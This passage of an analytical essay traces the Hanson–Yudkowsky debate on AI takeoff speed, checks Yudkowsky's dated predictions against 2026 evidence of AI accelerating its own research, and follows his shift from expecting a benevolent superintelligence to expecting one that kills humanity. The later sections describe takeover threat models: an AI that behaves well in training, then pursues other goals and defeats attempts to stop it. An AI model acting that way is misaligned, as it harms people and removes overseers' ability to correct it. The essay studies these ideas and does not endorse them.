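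Both More and the later Yudkowsky would therefore expect ordinary economic growth before a superintelligence exists, so seeing it doesn't favor either view. Such growth fits Yudkowsky's 1998 comment less well, because at the time he expected wealth and progress to speed up visibly during Horizon.

### Returns on research

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improve each other until its costs are so low that it could dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal brains or human brains. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky thought that once an AI had nanotechnology, economic output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude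 in little more than a week.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the dispute as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment and used human evolution to set a lower limit on those returns. He argued that a fairly small number of genetic changes separates chimpanzees from people, so modest changes in design can bring very large gains. Christiano objected that evolution did not select apes for usefulness, whereas engineers will push for usefulness at every stage, so their progress should be smoother.

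AI companies now provide some data on one part of this, how much AI speeds up the people who build it. METR (2026) cites two self-reported estimates, about fourfold from Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model and about twofold from a METR study, and both reports urge great caution. Anthropic also says its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down, while more recent ones speed developers up.

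None of these figures is an estimate of returns. Estimating returns would require knowing whether doubling the speed of research yields enough progress to speed up the next round by as much again. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed for METR a model of whether this feedback could sustain itself.

Eight times as much code has come with only two to four times the productivity, which suggests that writing code is no longer the main constraint. The main constraint may now be computing power for experiments, because a lab with twice as many ideas still needs machines to test them. If so, AI research would speed up only about as fast as companies add chips, whereas Yudkowsky's takeoff requires large gains while computing power stays roughly constant.

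### The dated claims

Yudkowsky attached conditions to most of his dates. The table gives each claim with its conditions, and how it stands in December 2026.

| Claim from 1998 | Condition or qualification | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Singularity 2005" | A target date, "not a prediction" | Target missed |
| A singularity between 2005 and 2030 | A guess, matching Vinge's range | Open until the end of 2030 |
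| An AI of "transhuman technological and scientific capabilities" inside five years | Computing power equal to a human brain, and a Manhattan Project to help him | Untested, since he never had such a project |
| The same AI in about ten years | Much less computing power, but a substantial fraction of the 1998 Internet | Untested for the same reason |
| A singularity between one hour and one year later | Such an AI already exists | Open |
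| Ten years as the longest stall at human level | A seed AI has reached human level but has no spare computing power | Open |

Yudkowsky gave the five-year estimate on 18 September 1998, adding that it required no further technical progress outside his own field. He thought humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". The estimate looks badly overconfident, because the approach that later worked used far more computing power and digital text than existed in the late 1990s. It isn't strictly false, though, because it was conditional on a Manhattan Project for AI at the time, and nobody can now test what that would have achieved.

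His forecasts for his own institute were easier to prove wrong. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) set a target of 2010, with 2005 preferable. Garfinkel quotes a 2001 forecast that the institute's AI would reach transhumanity "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but it had not done so by 2020.

Nobody knows when Yudkowsky's period of one hour to one year begins, which is also a problem for his claim. In September 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. If that counts as transhuman scientific ability, his claim implies a singularity by September 2027. Yudkowsky would probably require more, since he meant an AI with transhuman ability in technology and science generally.

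Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked out bad predictions and that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He argued that the record was still mixed at best, and that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk special weight. One respondent agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but preferred to correct for that and still take the underlying worldview seriously. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped the post's overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly. The exchange was about how far to trust Yudkowsky now, and it does not change the fact that his predicted dates were wrong.

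### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The best recent evidence for Yudkowsky comes from figures OpenAI published in November 2026. They show how badly 13 models predict unseen text from OpenAI's own code, a measure called loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. The faster fall also came while AI was taking over more of the labs' coding, as one would expect if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

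But gw offers an explanation that doesn't involve feedback from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. OpenAI could then apply all that work at once, on computing power it had not yet used for training at this scale. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat". nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 came from the same training methods that had sped up OpenAI a year earlier, and doubts that coding agents were the cause.

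Other measures do not show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December on why two broader capability indices stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use long outputs, which loss does not measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan still takes the feedback loop seriously, and writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

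There is some direct evidence of AI doing AI research. By April 2026, AI agents had four credited contributions in the NanoGPT speedrun. METR warns that the relevant ideas may have been in the agents' training data, so the contributions may not be new discoveries.

Hanson's preferred measure was growth in world output. He noted in 1998 that growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years without any faster brains, and that a century of faster computers had not changed it much. When another member of the list suggested that computers might eventually do most of the world's thinking, Hanson reckoned that even this might only make output double every two years. World output still grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Hanson is fair to say that nothing like explosive growth has begun, though Yudkowsky no longer expects to see such growth before a takeoff.

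The loss figures may provide more evidence, and sooner. If gw is right, the fast decline in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and spare computing power. If AI is already speeding up its own development, the decline should continue or steepen, even without a matching increase in chips or staff.

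## Why Yudkowsky expected a good outcome and later changed his mind

Whether a hard takeoff turns out well depends on what the superintelligence wants. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought it would want whatever is right. In his comment for Hanson, he asked whether the singularity is a good thing, answered "Yes", and added that this was the one answer he could elegantly program into an AI.

### The 1998 argument

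Yudkowsky started from the premise that moral questions have true answers, as questions in physics do, even if no human knows them. He argued that a superintelligence would be better at working out the answers, more likely to be influenced by them and better equipped to act on them. Someone who wants to do good but doesn't know what good is should therefore, he concluded, create a superintelligence and let it decide. He admitted that the whole argument depended on the premise, and that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality is arbitrary and comes from evolution.

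The argument doesn't imply that humans would survive, and Yudkowsky knew this when he put the singularity before humanity at the start of his comment. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) explained how he had reached this view. He had once been sure that superintelligences would be ethical, and had assumed they would therefore upgrade him into one of them. He was still sure they would be ethical, but now thought they might take people apart for spare atoms if that was more efficient. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for all of humanity. He reasoned that every earlier generation had died, and that sooner or later some generation would have to choose between the singularity and extinction.

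In the companion essay, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's prospects depended on three questions: whether superintelligences would need the atoms, whether they would value people, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value people, everyone would die. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said the arguments changed every month. He concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" what a superintelligence would want. His most plausible candidate was the experience of pleasure.

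This is consistent with the "Yes" in his comment, because he meant that the outcome would be good by a standard nobody yet knew. But someone who read only the comment could easily miss how little he was promising.

### An AI without fixed goals

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to reason about morality in much the same way, using what he called an interim goal system. The AI would start with no goal and reason that either some outcomes are truly better than others or none are. If none are, its choice makes no difference, so it can ignore that case. Suppose two options are worth a and b if some outcomes are better, and 0 if none are. If the chance that some outcomes are better is p, the options' expected values are pa and pb, so the AI would make the same choice for any p above zero. It should therefore act as though something is worth doing, and begin by becoming intelligent enough to find out what.

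By February 1999 Yudkowsky was telling Bostrom that this kind of logic would generate goals in posthuman minds "totally independent of what goals they start with". He described this as a formal result, and Bostrom replied, "What?!?"

Yudkowsky objected to fixed goals on technical grounds because their meaning could change as the AI rewrote itself. An AI told to serve humans might come to count robots as humans, or extermination as service. If its reasoning went wrong, it would keep pursuing the goal. An AI with interim goals would act only for reasons it had worked out, so he expected it to stop if the reasoning failed. When someone on the list proposed that an AI should pursue its own long-term rational self-interest, Yudkowsky called any goal that the AI could not reach by pure logic a "coercion".

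In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined that he and Bostrom each built an AI with almost the same architecture. Bostrom's would begin with the goal of maximising joy, with no justification for it and no mechanism for questioning it. Yudkowsky's would begin with an interim goal system. Yudkowsky's design is safe only against errors that leave the AI without a reason to act. A subtler error could leave it with a bad goal and what looked like a good reason for pursuing it.

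He also doubted that fixed goals would last. In the companion essay he argued that a goal grounded in truth would fit with everything else the AI learned, while nothing else would support an arbitrary one. If the arbitrary goal faded at any stage of self-improvement, it would never come back. He compared this to intelligent people replacing the aims evolution gave them with their own. He gave an 85% chance that there is some point beyond which these "logical" goals are certain to win out over arbitrary ones, and he was nearly certain that they would do so in practice even without such a point.

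### Bostrom's park benches

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, took the opposite view in his comment for Hanson. He thought a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values. People who expected it to revolt and choose a worthier purpose were, he thought, at best describing human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He found it plausible that one could want only to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build it. He expected the builders' values to shape the future if they made no serious mistake.

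Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about this on the Extropians list in December 1998. Bostrom said that people already know some moral truths, such as that nobody should torture the innocent for slight amusement. He suggested that it might also be right to postpone the singularity by a year if that greatly improved everyone's chances of surviving it. Yudkowsky would say only that such torture was "not right" with at least 90% probability, though he said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He thought that if human survival really mattered, superintelligences would see that for themselves. If morality did not bind them, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

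Bostrom replied that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. A superintelligence might recognise good and bad without being motivated to do good, so its builders should give it strong moral drives and make it value human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined an AI with too rigid a definition keeping people alive and screaming for trillions of years because it would not let them change even enough to escape boredom. He gave imposed goals a 1% chance of producing a paradise in a case where the alternative was extermination. Bostrom (1998) thought the risk of endless torment was slim and that safeguards could reduce it further, for example by letting humans override the AI's other rules democratically. But he admitted that if the builders got the values wrong, humanity might be finished.

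### Would a moral truth move a superintelligence?

Yudkowsky's reply to Bostrom gave good reasons to fear a badly written goal, but no reason to think that a mind without a moral goal would acquire one by learning moral facts. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must feel some pull towards doing it. Even if that is true of people, it may be because they already care about being good. A machine could predict every moral judgement correctly and use the predictions only to make more park benches.

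The claim that logical goals would win has a similar gap. An AI that wants park benches would judge any change to its goals by how many benches would result, so it would have a strong reason to keep the goal it has. It might fail, since it could introduce errors when it rewrites itself. But those errors could take its goals in any direction, and Yudkowsky gave no good reason to expect them to lead towards moral truth.

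Yudkowsky's expectation of a good outcome was better justified for his own design, because an AI with interim goals would at least be looking for the right answer. But its programmers would still have to specify what counts as finding it. That would be hard for Yudkowsky, who wrote "I ain't got a clue" about objective morality in January 1999.

The calculation behind the interim goal system also leaves out an important case, in which things matter but the superintelligence doesn't care about them. Yudkowsky could ignore a world in which nothing matters, but not this one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a superintelligence that acts on moral truth is worth 100, one that ignores it is worth −100, and not building one is worth 0. Building one is then worthwhile only if the chance that it acts on moral truth is above 50%. If humanity would otherwise destroy itself, so that not building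 one is also worth −100, any chance above zero is enough.

Yudkowsky's hurry makes more sense in the second case. He told Bostrom that he did not morally care when the singularity happened, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so. He was rushing because he thought a longer wait made it more likely that humanity would wipe itself out. Bostrom answered that even on Yudkowsky's view it would be wise to protect people, since the universe has plenty of resources and human life might turn out to have great moral value. This is a strong reply because sparing humanity would use very little of a superintelligence's resources, and extinction could not be undone.

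Bostrom therefore had the better argument about motivation, while Yudkowsky saw more clearly how hard it would be to write down the right values. Yudkowsky later accepted both points.

### From the race against nanotechnology to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky had begun to worry about human extinction by the time of the 1998 debate, but the worry had not changed his plans. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled hearing other enthusiasts say, in 1997 or 1998, that nanotechnology would be easy to defend against. He objected that people could not even secure computer networks, where they control every one and zero, and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. During that argument he noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth was at risk. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason for what he already planned to do.

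Yudkowsky retreated slightly in March 1999, when he told the list that he had "decoupled" interim goal systems from objective morality. The AI would now assume only that one option in each choice was "most correct", and people could add "to the AI" after that phrase if they wished. The design no longer depended on a disputed philosophical claim, but it became harder to see why the option most correct to the AI would be good for anybody else.

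In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky still expected a seed AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". He now counted billions of deaths as at least a partial failure, and thought most supporters wanted to share the singularity with as much of humanity as possible. He thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States, but wanted supporters to prepare for government interference. He wanted them to oppose regulation of AI development, or evade it if it passed, and thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China.

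The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started in July 2000 with funding from Brian Atkins. Yudkowsky dates his first real doubt to the same year. In his September 2008 essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he says it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. The obvious answer was that if nothing is right, respecting their wishes isn't right either, but such people would still have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected those wishes. This contradicted his belief that nobody could have a justified conflict of interest over the singularity. Atkins would probably have been one of these people, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences.

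Yudkowsky therefore began working on a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. He thought he was fixing a minor problem in a sound theory. To do this, he had to ask for the first time exactly how programmers could put a morality into an AI, and he later said that asking this question mattered far more than his reasons for starting the work. He also identified the central flaw in the old argument, which was his assumption that whatever is right must be an argument that compels every possible mind.

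In 1998 Yudkowsky expected good behaviour to follow from intelligence, and he warned programmers not to build it in. By June 2001 he treated benevolence as an engineering problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features an AI would need to be "Friendly", his word for benevolent.

Yudkowsky places the final break later still. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says that his "folly broke" when he fully understood the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Natural selection does this without understanding or caring about anything. A superintelligence could likewise be extremely good at reaching its goals without those goals being good. He probably realised this around 2003, but he warns that he is unsure of the order of events, let alone the years, and that people who were there had already corrected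 him once. The documents from 1998 to 2001 are therefore better evidence than his memories of when his position changed, though we know why it changed only from his memories.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a new aim for a Friendly AI, which was to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and to act on that. That December, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter he later wrote with Bostrom, ends with the problem of ensuring that AIs more intelligent than humans use their intelligence for good.

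### Yudkowsky's current view

Yudkowsky now thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, made the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot precisely choose the goals of the AI systems they train. A system may behave as its developers hoped during training and still have goals that lead it to act very differently once it is far more capable. A superintelligence with such goals would kill people even without hating them, because it would use the matter and energy they need to live and would be able to defeat any attempt to stop it.

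Bostrom had asked why anyone would build a superintelligence that wanted park benches. Nobody would have to choose that goal, because training could produce an equally strange one by accident. Yudkowsky had considered superintelligences with arbitrary goals in 1998, under the heading "weird motivations", and rated them "very slightly plausible".

The most disputed step in the argument is the one from imperfect goals to human extinction. Developers might give their systems goals close enough to the ones they want, or find and correct mistakes while the systems are still weak. A soft takeoff would give them more time to do this. Yudkowsky doubts that the extra time would be enough, because a correction that works on a weak system may fail on one that can outthink the people testing it. By then they could not try again.

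Despite this reversal, Yudkowsky still believes, as in 1998, that machines can become far more intelligent than people, could then remake the physical world, and might take humans apart for their atoms. He also still distrusts goals that programmers write by hand. During the 2008 debate with Hanson, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he rejected the idea of an AI that values "a bag of things" its programmers like, such as libertarianism or making people happy.

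Yudkowsky has since given up two of the main claims in his 1998 comment, that the singularity was good and that it was inevitable. In 2000 he was planning how to get around AI regulation. He and Soares now want governments to agree on an international ban on developing superintelligence, and they think it is still possible to stop anyone from building it.
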